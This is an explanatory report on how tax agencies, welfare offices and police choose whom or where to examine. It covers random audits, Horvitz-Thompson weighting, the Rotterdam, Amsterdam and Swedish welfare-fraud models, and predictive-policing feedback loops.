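The IRS can see from its targeted audits how often its selection models pick returns with unpaid tax, but not how much unpaid tax the models miss. To estimate that amount, it also audits returns chosen at random, whatever their risk scores. It knows in advance how likely each return is to be chosen. If every return is equally likely to be chosen, the audited returns differ from the rest only by chance.

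The hypothetical benefits office from the start of this report closed 995,000 claims without examining them. If it now checks 1,000 of those at random and finds 19 wrong, it can estimate that 1.9% of the unselected claims, about 18,900, are wrong. Because of sampling error, the true number could be anywhere from roughly 10,500 to 27,300. Since the model led staff to 1,500 wrong claims, it found roughly 5% to 13% of all wrong claims, a share that the office could not estimate from the hit rate alone.

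The sample has to include cases that the model did not flag. For *Undisclosed foreign income in Self Assessment by UK residents, 2018 to 2019*, HMRC, Britain's tax authority, compared tax returns with data on people's income abroad. It assumed that the 2.4 million people (77%) who had consistently declared their foreign income were compliant, and drew its random sample only from the other 23%, whose returns showed a discrepancy. The sample could therefore show how often a discrepancy meant unpaid tax, but not whether any of the 2.4 million were hiding income.

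### The National Research Program

The IRS conducts random audits through its National Research Program, which uses a stratified sample. The agency sorts individual returns into groups by reported income, self-employment and claims for certain tax credits, then draws at random from each group. This lets it include enough returns from small groups, such as very high earners. Examiners check the sampled returns almost line by line, whereas an ordinary audit concentrates on particular issues.

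The IRS uses the results mainly to estimate the tax gap (the difference between the tax people owe and what they pay on time), to estimate improper payments of tax credits, and to update the models that select returns for ordinary audits, such as DIF. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, note that the IRS does not use its targeted audits to estimate DIF's risk model, which protects DIF from a feedback loop.

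Random audits can also reveal errors that don't show on a return. According to GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), about 1.9 million taxpayers a year reported a loss or no income for 2014 and 2015, and audits would have moved about 37% of them into a higher income group. A selection method that relied on reported income would have put those people in the wrong group.

The first research sample, for 2001, contained about 45,000 returns. From 2006 to 2015, the IRS sampled between 12,500 and 14,200 returns a year and combined three years for each estimate. It then cut the sample to 3,400 for 2016 and 4,000 for 2017, citing declining resources. The study of racial disparities used random audits from 2010 to 2014. At 4,000 a year, the IRS would need 18 years to collect that many.

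### Weighting each return by its chance of selection

When some returns are more likely to enter the sample than others, a simple average of the results is misleading. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator corrects for this by dividing each result by that return's probability of selection:

estimated total = Σ (yᵢ / pᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the unpaid tax found on return i, pᵢ is the probability that the sample would include that return, and the sum covers the audited returns.

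Suppose a small tax office has 900 ordinary returns and 100 risky ones. It audits three ordinary returns and four risky ones, so an ordinary return has a 1 in 300 chance of an audit and a risky return has a 1 in 25 chance.

| Audited return | Group | Unpaid tax found | Weight (1/p) | Weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ordinary | $0 | 300 | $0 |
| B | Ordinary | $0 | 300 | $0 |
| C | Ordinary | $300 | 300 | $90,000 |
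| D | Risky | $0 | 25 | $0 |
| E | Risky | $1,000 | 25 | $25,000 |
| F | Risky | $2,000 | 25 | $50,000 |
| G | Risky | $4,000 | 25 | $100,000 |
| Total | | $7,300 | 1,000 | $265,000 |

The estimate is $265,000 in unpaid tax, or $265 per return. The unweighted average is $1,043 per return, about four times as high, because risky returns make up more than half the sample but only a tenth of the population.

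The estimator is unbiased, so over many repeated draws the office's estimates would average out to the true total. A return enters the sample with probability pᵢ and then counts as yᵢ / pᵢ, so its average contribution is yᵢ. A single estimate can still be far off. If the office had audited a correct return instead of C, its estimate would have fallen by a third. The method also cannot account for any return with no chance of selection.

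### How much 1,000 random audits can show

If 1,000 simple random audits find errors on 10% of returns, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 1,000) ≈ 0.019

or about 1.9 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 8.1% and 11.9%. The margin is almost the same for a country with a million taxpayers as for one with a hundred million, which is why a small programme can describe a very large population.

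Random audits work less well for rare offences. If one return in 1,000 contains a particular fraud, 1,000 random audits will find one case on average, and there is a 37% chance that they will find none. Finding none would still be compatible with a true rate of about three in 1,000. Estimating the rate to within a fifth of its true value would take about 96,000 audits. An agency looking for a rare scheme will usually do better by following tips or by sampling heavily from the groups where it expects to find it, though such sampling depends on having guessed those groups correctly.

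### Combining random and targeted audits

The IRS runs its research audits and its targeted audits separately. Henderson and colleagues, three of whom worked at the IRS, tested whether one set of audits could do both jobs. They simulated audit selection using research audits from 2006 to 2014, for which they already knew the result of every return. Each year an algorithm chose 600 returns from more than 10,000 and received the results a year later. The first two years' choices were random because the algorithm had no results to learn from yet.

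The simplest method, greedy selection, audits the returns with the highest predicted adjustment. Epsilon-greedy usually does the same, but with a small probability, epsilon, it picks a return at random. Optimism-based selection adds a bonus to returns whose predicted adjustment is uncertain, because the actual adjustment might be large and the audit provides information for improving the model either way. All three estimate the average unpaid tax by applying the model's predictions to the whole population.

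The researchers devised Adaptive Bin Sampling, which makes risky returns more likely to be selected but keeps the draw random. The method may first take a few of the highest-scoring returns automatically. It then groups the rest into bins by predicted risk. For each audit, it draws a bin, with riskier bins more likely to be drawn, and then picks a return at random from that bin.

Suppose three bins contain 700, 200 and 100 returns, and each draw has a 10%, 30% and 60% chance, respectively, of coming from them. A return in the riskiest bin is 42 times as likely to be selected as one in the safest bin, but both have a known chance, so Horvitz-Thompson weights can correct the estimate. A tuning parameter moves the scheme closer to greedy selection or to an even lottery. The agency can also set a minimum chance for each bin so that no audited return gets an enormous weight.

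The researchers ran each method 20 times on different subsets of the data. Bias is the average error in the estimates of average unpaid tax, and spread is the standard deviation of that error across runs. The last column counts audits that changed the tax by less than $200.

| Method | Tax found | Bias | Spread | Little or no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
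| Optimism-based, best setting | $42.4m | 15.3% | 9.4% | 38.6% |
| Epsilon-greedy, estimate from model | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Epsilon-greedy, estimate from random picks only | $41.3m | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, higher revenue | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, lower spread | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| Random only | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

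Every method except random selection found about the same amount of tax, given the uncertainty in the results. Adaptive Bin Sampling therefore removed nearly all the bias with little loss of revenue. Estimates based only on epsilon-greedy's random picks are unbiased in theory, so their 4.3% bias comes from the very small sample.

An unbiased estimate can still be inaccurate. The typical error, combining bias and spread, was about 10% for the biased method (epsilon-greedy with a model-based estimate), 15% for random audits and 25% for the steadier version of Adaptive Bin Sampling. Henderson and colleagues still consider biased estimates unacceptable for many public uses, with good reason. They could measure the bias only because they knew the result for every return. A real agency would not know how wrong its model was, but it could calculate a random sample's margin of error from the sample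 itself.

The methods that found more tax also tended to select people with higher incomes. Optimism-based selection favored high incomes the most but found no more tax than greedy selection. The model's errors were larger for high incomes, so the method's bonus for uncertainty led it to keep selecting those returns. According to the paper, the IRS was already using results from this research to improve how it selects audits.

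### Using AI to draw the research sample

The IRS has begun using machine learning to select returns for its research sample. For 2019, it drew 4,000 returns in the traditional way and 4,000 with models that predict the risk of error and the tax at stake. GAO describes two samples within the new method. AI Sample 1 has 1,500 returns drawn at random from groups based partly on how much the returns could reveal about new or rarely seen errors, and every return has a chance of being selected. AI Sample 2 has 2,500 returns that are likely to produce a large change in tax.

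AI Sample 1 can represent the whole population, but AI Sample 2 resembles a targeted audit and cannot do so on its own. The programme's independent check may therefore have shrunk to about a tenth of its 2015 size. If the 2015 sample and AI Sample 1 were both simple random samples, the margin of error at a 10% error rate would rise from 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points.

The loss of precision is greater for smaller groups. The research sample used to include more than 2,500 returns claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit each year, but the redesigned sample has had fewer than 500. At an error rate of 25%, that widens the margin of error from about 1.7 to 3.8 percentage points. IRS officials told GAO they were exploring ways to fill such gaps with data from targeted audits. That would bring selective labels back into the estimate unless the agency can correct for how it chose those returns.

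GAO mainly criticized the IRS for not fully documenting the models. Several key documents were drafts, and no set of them contained everything an analyst would need to run or update the models. The IRS also had no plan for evaluating the new method, although it had already stopped using the traditional one after 2019. According to the web page for GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), by August 2025 the IRS had completed three of the six recommendations, all three about documentation. It had also written an evaluation plan but had paused work on a process for validating the models because of competing priorities.

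### What examiners miss

A random sample solves the problem of which returns to examine, but examiners can still overlook unpaid tax on those returns. The IRS tries to correct for this with detection controlled estimation, which compares examiners. If one examiner consistently finds more unreported income than another on similar returns, the method treats the difference as income the second examiner missed. It then adjusts the results upward to estimate what a hypothetical best examiner would have found.

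For 2014 to 2016, this adjustment raised the estimate of tax lost each year through individuals' underreporting from $145 billion to $278 billion, so nearly half of the published estimate is tax that examiners did not find. For sole proprietors, people who own an unincorporated business alone, the adjustment raised the estimate from $34 billion to $80 billion.

The adjustment could be too low, because comparing examiners will not reveal evasion that they all miss. It could also be too high, because if the examiner who reports the most is sometimes wrong, the method will spread those mistakes to everyone else's results. The IRS cannot check the adjustment by auditing the same people again, because officials say it is not allowed to audit a taxpayer twice. In one pilot, specialists in very wealthy taxpayers and the program's usual examiners reviewed the same returns with incomes above $30 million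 and generally identified different issues. A score trained on research audits presumably fails to detect the issues that the usual examiners miss.

Other countries make similar adjustments. HMRC's *Non-detection multipliers for measuring tax gaps* (2020) explains that Britain multiplies its audit results to allow for what officers miss. Australia's tax office uses the midpoint of international ranges, so errors in other countries' estimates could carry over into its own.

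Random audits measure only the errors that a competent examiner can detect. The results are enough to compare selected with unselected returns if examiners are equally thorough with both, but they are a much less reliable measure of total tax evasion.

### The burden on honest taxpayers and the lost revenue

The strongest moral objection to random audits is that they put honest people through an examination without any reason to suspect them. In the experiment by Henderson and colleagues, more than half of the random audits changed almost nothing, and these line-by-line audits are more demanding than ordinary ones. But at least 37% of the targeted audits also changed almost nothing. Auditing a random sample of 4,000 from around 150 million returns affects about one taxpayer in 37,000, and the results can show when a model is burdening a much larger group without good reason.

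Random audits also recover less money, about $5,000 less per audit than the other methods in the experiment. For 4,000 audits a year, the difference would be roughly $20 million, a small price for checking a system that collects trillions of dollars. Examiners' time is harder to spare, since one in four revenue agents left the IRS between January and May 2025, according to Holtzblatt (2026), *The State of Federal Tax Administration in 2026*.

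### Britain's random enquiries

HMRC also selects a very small share of self-assessment returns at random. HMRC's *Enquiry Manual* tells officers never to reject one of these cases because it looks low-risk, since the sample would then no longer be random. Officers must handle these cases the same way as risk-based ones. They must also check that the taxpayer has claimed every relief that might be due, so an honest person may benefit from the enquiry.

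Officers must treat taxpayers the same way whether HMRC selected them at random or on the basis of risk. This helps keep the results comparable, but it also means that someone picked by chance may believe they are under suspicion.

The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *Who does and doesn't pay taxes* found underpayments in 36% of random audits of returns for 1999 to 2009. HMRC's *Tax gaps* (2024) estimated from random audits that 30% of self-assessment returns for 2020–21 understated the tax due, up from about 23% in the preceding years. Most of the increase came from errors of less than £500. The 2020–21 rate was 39% among business taxpayers and 24% among others. HMRC combines these results with data from its other enquiries to estimate the tax gap.

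### The delayed American estimate

The IRS has not published the tax gap update due in autumn 2025. EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest* reported on 17 November 2026 that the projection for 2022 was still the most recent. The IRS based that projection largely on audits of returns for 2014 to 2016. Johnson writes in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that the machine-learning research programme he started at the IRS is still in place, so the delay does not mean the research has stopped.

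IRS chief executive Frank Bisignano has questioned the usefulness of the tax gap estimates and wants to know how much of the gap is "addressable". That figure may be a better guide for managers, but Bell (*IRS delays release of latest Tax Gap amount*, 2026) suspects that the agency is withholding the report because tax collections may be falling. The missing update covers 2023, before the staff cuts, so it would provide a baseline but could not show the effect of the cuts.

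Meanwhile, targeted audits collected $3.5 billion less in fiscal 2025, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*. NPR's *The IRS slashed its staff. One result?* (2026) reports that audits of partnerships fell by 76% between 2023 and 2025, and that Bisignano told lawmakers the agency was using technology to target audits more efficiently. To confirm that, the IRS would need both a higher hit rate and recent random audits that show how much unpaid tax the technology misses.

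New tax rules make old audits less useful. By mid-April 2026, 25 million filers had claimed a new deduction for overtime pay. Holtzblatt thinks this number is high enough to raise concerns about errors, but expects no reliable data on compliance before the deduction expires at the end of 2028.

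## Welfare-fraud models in Rotterdam, Amsterdam and Sweden

Welfare agencies seldom let outsiders test how they choose whom to investigate for fraud. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, and its media partners did so in Rotterdam, Sweden and Amsterdam. Rotterdam gave them a working model but not the results of its investigations. In Sweden they obtained investigation results but not the model. Amsterdam disclosed several versions of its model and ran the journalists' tests on its own data.

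### Rotterdam's model

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to help choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring people in an average year. Some only had to send in documents, but investigators visited others at home and reportedly went through their laundry and counted toothbrushes. In 2023, Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED published a test of the model, which Braun, Constantaras and colleagues describe in *Suspicion Machines Methodology*.

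The model was a gradient boosting machine, a series of 500 decision trees. Each tree applies up to nine tests to a person's data, such as whether the person is a woman, and produces a number based on the results. Each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones, and the model combines their numbers into a risk score between 0 and 1. The 315 inputs included age, gender, neighbourhood, past relationships, about 20 measures of language, and caseworkers' comments on a person's appearance.

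Rotterdam trained its model on 12,707 past investigations, according to PS News (2023). About half of the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with 21% of recipients checked at random. The data mixed random checks with anonymous tips and themed investigations, which might target all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. It included only 52 people under 27, when a representative set would have had about 880. Yet age affected the score more than any other input, and younger people scored higher.

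To isolate the effect of gender, the journalists made two copies of the training data, changing everyone to a woman in one and to a man in the other. They left the other inputs alone and scored both copies. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to land in the high-risk group. When the journalists changed the language inputs in the same way, people with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely to be in the high-risk group as people with good Dutch. A profile combining several traits of a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be high-risk as a single Dutch man's profile.

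This method shows what raises a score, but not whether the higher score is a mistake. The city had withheld the outcome of each investigation, so the journalists could not check whether women or young people broke the rules more often. The language inputs are easier to criticise because the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers selection by language to be indirect discrimination by origin. Rotterdam later acknowledged that these inputs were an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background.

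The model was also not very accurate. According to internal documents, it was 50% better than random selection at predicting fraud. If that refers to the hit rate, about 32 of every 100 people it selected had broken a rule, compared with 21 of every 100 chosen at random. The AI ethicist Margaret Mitchell, who reviewed the performance data for the journalists, called it "essentially random guessing". That seems too harsh if the 50% figure is right. By comparison, though, Britain's model for benefit advances did about three times as well as random selection.

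Rotterdam stopped using the model in 2021, two years before the journalists published their findings. According to a WIRED article on the Pulitzer Center website, government-backed auditors had found that residents could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them, and that some of its data could bias the results. The city told Braun and colleagues that it had also found bias in its own tests, and that it had changed the inputs four times before abandoning the model. In 2023 it was working on a replacement but would not share the details.

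### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam began designing its own model, Smart Check, in 2019. It scored new welfare applications and was meant to replace the caseworkers who decided which ones to send to investigators. More than half of those investigations found nothing wrong. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, raise the hit rate, and treat different groups more equally than its caseworkers did. It expected to save €2.4 million a year, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), part of an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

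The model used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. It left out gender, nationality and age, and its designers avoided inputs such as postcodes that might stand in for ethnicity. They also chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets staff see how it reached a score. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, one employee would check whether a selected application deserved an investigation, another would investigate, and a third would make the final decision.

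A council representing welfare recipients still wanted the project stopped. It argued in March 2022 that the model was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. In response, the city removed some inputs, including age, but continued the project.

A model can treat groups differently even if it does not know who belongs to them, because the remaining inputs may be related to nationality or gender. The city therefore compared the model's errors across groups. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first version:

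| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants selected | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of selected applicants who were false positives | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of all applicants who were false positives | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with sound applications who were selected | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on three of these measures, but on the second it disadvantaged Dutch applicants, because it was wrong more often when it selected them. The city decided to equalise the third measure, the false positive share, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It rejected the second measure as too focused on efficiency.

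The choice matters because the two groups' applications needed investigating at different rates. The figures in the table imply rates of about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants in the test data. So 530 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants had sound applications, compared with 403 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants. If the model wrongly selected 150 of every 1,000 applicants in each group, it would meet the city's standard exactly. But a Dutch person with a sound application would have a 28% chance of being selected (150/530), and a non-Dutch person a 37% chance (150/403).

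More generally, these measures are linked by the formula

F = p/(1 − p) × (1 − h)/h × s

where F is the chance that the model selects someone with a sound application, p is the share of the group whose applications need investigating, h is the hit rate, and s is the share of problem applications that the model selects. If two groups have the same h and s but a different p, they must have a different F unless the model makes no false positives. No adjustment can remove this conflict, so the city had to decide which inequality mattered most.

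Lighthouse Reports goes too far in saying that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another. A more accurate model could narrow several gaps at once, though it could not close them all while the groups differed in p. The value of p also depended on officials' judgment of what needed investigating, which the city admitted was subjective.

### Reweighting the training data

The city tested the first version on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-examined the ones it selected, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly select people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly select men than women. The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which few authorities do before introducing a model. Unlike the model, the caseworkers wrongly selected women and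 Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the city gave some past cases more weight than others in training. Suppose the training data contain 100 applications from Western applicants, 40 of which needed investigating, and 100 from non-Western applicants, 60 of which did. Counting each of those 40 as 1.25 cases and each of those 60 as 0.83 makes both totals 50. Swapping the two weights does the same for the sound applications. The weighted data then show no overall link between nationality and problems, so training is less likely to make the model rely on inputs that stand in for nationality.

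After reweighting, the model wrongly selected almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants, but the difference in hit rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew. Among people with sound applications, full-time parents had already been more likely to be selected than others, and that gap widened too. The city had not checked for bias against parents.

Errors can move from one group to another because the model applies a single scoring rule to everyone. For example, if it gives less weight to the number of past addresses and more to savings, the scores of migrants who have moved often will fall, but those of parents with little money may rise. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, also objected that equal treatment of migrants as a whole does not guarantee equal treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in a particular district.

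### The live pilot

Amsterdam ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model in the spring and summer of 2023. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly select women than men, and it wrongly selected Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Its errors had shifted to groups that caseworkers also tended to select wrongly. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model mostly led to more investigations, with about the same hit rate as the caseworkers.

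The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favourable account. It says the final evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The journalists' account of the model's performance is more convincing because they had the pilot's error counts and a plausible explanation. More than half of the training cases had needed investigation, but caseworkers normally selected only about 7% of people, so the threshold was probably too low for ordinary applicants. Raising it would have reduced the number of investigations.

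The city had good reason to be unsure whether the model was biased. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly selected 88 women and 72 men, that would be 22% more women than men. But chance alone would produce a difference at least that large in nearly one in five such pilots. The same percentage difference would be less likely to arise by chance if there were more errors. Testing for bias against the combinations of traits that worried de Zwart would have been even harder, because five yes-or-no traits divide 1,600 people into 32 groups averaging only 50 people each.

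The pilot also had no comparison group. The model replaced the caseworkers' selection entirely, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications. Random assignment, as in the Colorado child-protection trial, would have avoided this problem.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023 because the city could not rule out discrimination, and the city council agreed the following April. The pilot's manager had wanted about another year of testing. The city estimated it had spent €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte.

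The city then went back to selection by caseworkers, who by the city's own analysis were biased against women and Dutch nationals. Weeks before the decision, the city's executive had written in *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023) that bias in human decisions was at least as hard to detect as bias in an algorithm. The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but had postponed it several times by June 2025. Stopping the model was reasonable because it had brought no clear improvement to justify the risk, but the evidence on bias alone gave little reason to prefer the caseworkers.

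Some researchers doubt that technical corrections can do what Amsterdam wanted. In an April 2026 Cursor article, *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts says it is almost impossible to completely prevent algorithms from discriminating, partly because people can only really establish discrimination after it has happened. She would rather address its underlying causes than optimise a model afterwards.

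### What random checks revealed in Sweden

The Swedish Social Insurance Agency, Försäkringskassan, used a model to select parents who had claimed temporary parental benefit, which pays them to stay at home with a sick child. The agency refused for years to give journalists information about the model, but the ISF, an independent supervisory body, gave them data on it. The ISF had obtained the data for a 2018 report, which concluded that the model did not ensure equal treatment.

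Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* explains how they used the results of 6,129 investigations from 2017. The model had selected 5,082 of the people investigated, and the agency had chosen the other 1,047 at random. The first set showed how many women and men the model had wrongly selected. The random set was needed to estimate how many women and men had made no mistake in the first place:

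false positive rate for women = women wrongly selected / (all women claiming × share of women with no mistake)

Men made up 43.94% of the random sample, for example, so the journalists estimated that about 430,000 of the 977,730 claimants were men. They did the same for income, education and foreign background (being born abroad or having two parents who were). The table compares each group with its opposite, so a value of 1 would mean equal treatment.

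| Group | Chance of selection | Chance of selection without a mistake | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | over 1.5 | over 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Foreign background | nearly 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| No university degree | over 3.3 | over 3 | 1.19 |
| Income below the median | 2.97 | over 3 | 1.09 |

The case is clearest for women. Random checks showed that they made no more mistakes than men, yet the model selected them more often and was more often wrong about those it selected. For the other three groups, the agency could cite a higher hit rate, but each group made up a larger share of the people the model selected than of the people with mistakes in the random sample.

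A sample of 1,047 is small, but this has little effect on the false positive rates. In the random sample behind the agency's fraud estimates, about 20% of applications contained a mistake. If the true rate for a group were 23%, the share without a mistake would fall only from 80% to 77%, which would barely change the group's false positive rate. A more serious limitation is that the data is old, because the agency refused to release newer figures. The journalists also had no access to the model's inputs, so they could not explain the differences.

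The agency automatically sent the highest-scoring claimants to investigators who looked for intent, even though a mistake on a claim is not necessarily fraud. Its fraud estimates counted any sampled application with two or more wrongly paid days as intentional cheating, without investigating intent. That rule classed nearly a quarter of the applications with mistakes as fraud. A threshold of four days would have cut the figure to just over 6%.

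### The agency's reply and the regulator's action

The agency did not dispute the journalists' findings or method. It argued that selecting some groups more often did not disadvantage them, because a human investigator always made the final decision. It also said its models were more accurate than random selection. However, Amnesty International reports that people wrongly flagged by the system have complained of delays and legal hurdles in getting their benefits. The Dutch data protection authority rejected an argument similar to the agency's in the childcare benefits case, treating a greater chance of a manual check as a disadvantage in itself.

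The agency's own test for equal treatment was very lenient. A group passed the first step if its share of the model's selections was more than half and less than double its share of the random sample, and the two shares differed by no more than 30 percentage points. A group that made up 10% of claimants could therefore make up 19% of those selected and still pass. The agency looked at hits only if a group failed this step. When Lighthouse Reports applied the test to the 2017 data, only the education comparison failed the first step, and every group passed the second.

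Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, opened an investigation in June 2025. Its letter to the agency, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, cites the journalists' November 2024 article as one of the reasons. The agency then stopped using the model, as Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* reports. IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* closed the case without ordering any changes or imposing a fine.

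Försäkringskassan still uses data-driven methods for forecasts and various kinds of control, according to its 2026 report to the government, *Öka förmågan att använda AI och ny teknik genom datadrivet arbete*. A government inquiry has proposed that the agency develop its use of data further. Sweden's human rights institute (Institutet för mänskliga rättigheter) welcomed better data handling in its response, *Remissvar över betänkandet Ett datalyft mot fel, fusk och frånvaro*, but warned of discriminatory results and a lack of transparency. The government has also proposed a law-enforcement unit within the agency. IMY, which would supervise the unit's work, supported the data protection rules for it in its *Yttrande över En brottsbekämpande verksamhet hos Försäkringskassan*.

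## Predicting where to send police patrols

Place-based predictive policing uses records of past crime to forecast where crime will happen next, so that police can choose which streets to patrol. Unlike the Dutch and Swedish welfare models, it selects places rather than people. The best-known system is PredPol, which professors at the University of California, Los Angeles, derived from a model of earthquake aftershocks. It came out in 2011, according to The Markup (2021), a news site that investigates technology.

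In Sweden, random checks showed how common mistakes were among all claimants, but police have no such sample of crime. They learn of an offence when someone reports it or an officer comes across it, and officers come across more offences where they patrol. This is another case of selective labels, and PredPol's critics fear that it creates a feedback loop, in which patrols produce the records that justify the next patrols. According to one explanation cited in *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), the model suits earthquakes better than crime because seismographs are everywhere and record an earthquake wherever it happens.

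### From crime reports to a daily list

Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, describe the version that Los Angeles police tested. It used the date, time, type and address of each reported burglary, car theft and theft from a vehicle. The software divided each police division into squares of 150 by 150 metres, about the size of a city block. At 4 a.m. every day it estimated the rate of crime in each square:

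λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

λₙ(t) is the expected number of crimes per day in square n at time t. The background rate, μₙ, comes from the previous 365 days of records. The sum adds a temporary rise for each earlier crime in the square, where tᵢ is the time of that crime. On average, one crime triggers θ more, and ω sets how quickly the effect fades. Statisticians call this kind of model self-exciting because each event makes another more likely for a while.

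Suppose a square has a background rate of 0.02 burglaries a day, with θ = 0.2 and ω = 0.1. A day after a burglary, the extra risk is 0.2 × 0.1 × e^(−0.1), or about 0.018, which nearly doubles the rate. After 30 days, the extra risk has fallen to about 0.001.

The software put the 20 highest-ranked squares on a map, which officers received at roll call with instructions to "get in the box" when they had time. The lists changed slowly. In the Southwest division, 97% of one day's squares were on the next day's list, and 62% were still there a month later. If the records were skewed towards certain blocks, patrols would therefore keep returning to those blocks.

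### The Oakland simulation

In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac applied PredPol's published algorithm to drug crime in Oakland, California. They chose drug crime because a national health survey measures drug use independently of the police. They combined the survey with a simulated population that matched the city's demographics and estimated that drug users lived all over Oakland. Yet drug arrests were about 200 times as common in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere.

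Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about equal. To simulate a feedback loop, they assumed that officers would record 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. With those extra crimes in the data, the algorithm predicted with increasing confidence that most crime would occur in the squares it had already targeted.

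PredPol did not forecast drug crime. The company told Mic, for *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that it left drugs out because police can enforce drug laws selectively. Lum answered this and other objections in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), published by HRDAG, a group that analyses human rights data. She argued that any unevenly collected police data would cause the same problem. Another objection was that people do not always use drugs at home. She replied that most drug use happens indoors and that about 65% of the recorded incidents concerned possession.

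The study is good evidence that the algorithm reproduces a skew in its data. It is weaker evidence about burglary, because burglary records may be less skewed. The 20% increase was an assumption, and no one had measured it on real patrols.

### How far the loop can go

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analysed the loop mathematically using an urn of red and black balls. Each ball represents a recorded crime, and its colour shows which of two districts the crime was recorded in. Each day an officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the district of that colour. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

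If the two districts have equal crime, the share of red balls settles at a value that depends only on luck and the starting numbers (it follows a Beta distribution with the starting numbers as parameters). Police can't learn from the records that the districts are equal. If patrols find crime on 10% of visits to one district and 11% of visits to the other, the second district eventually gets every patrol, although it has only 52% of the crime.

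An invented example shows how the rule for dividing patrols affects the outcome. Two districts, North and South, have equal crime, and a patrol in either finds an offence half the time. The police start with 60 recorded crimes in North and 40 in South, perhaps because they used to patrol North more. They send out 100 patrols a month and add any offences found to the records. The table gives the average number of patrols sent to North.

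| How the police divide patrols | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to records | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| In proportion to the square of records | 69 | 74 | 79 | 83 |
| All to the district with more records | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| By the square of records, with weighted discoveries | 69 | 60 | 57 | 55 |

When patrols are proportional to records, North's 60 patrols find 30 crimes and South's 40 find 20, so North keeps its original 60% share of the records. Making patrols proportional to the square of the records favours the leading district more strongly, so North gets more and more patrols. Sending every patrol to the leading district is closest to PredPol's ranked list. Patrols then find no crimes in South, so its records can never catch up.

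The last row shows the effect of correcting for this by dividing each discovery by the chance of a patrol in that district, as Horvitz-Thompson weighting does for tax audits. In the first month, a patrol has a 69% chance of going to North and a 31% chance of going to South. The patrols find about 35 crimes in North and 15 in South, and dividing by those chances brings both figures to about 50. The records become 110 for North and 90 for South, and North's share of patrols moves towards half.

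Ensign and colleagues' correction discards some crime discoveries instead of weighting them. If 90% of patrols go to one district, it discards 90% of the crimes discovered there and 10% of those discovered in the other. In simulations that paired the two busiest areas in the Oakland data, the uncorrected urn model sent every patrol to the busiest, which should have received 56.7%. The corrected model settled at about the right share. The correction also kept forecasts from PredPol's algorithm near the right share, though they still fluctuated a good deal.

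As with tax audits, weighting works only if every district has some chance of a patrol, so a force that follows a fixed daily list would have to send some patrols elsewhere at random.

### When the data come from victims

The loop is weaker when victims supply the data, because people can report a burglary whether or not an officer is nearby. Victims or witnesses make about 80% of crime reports and police on the scene make about 6%, according to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024).

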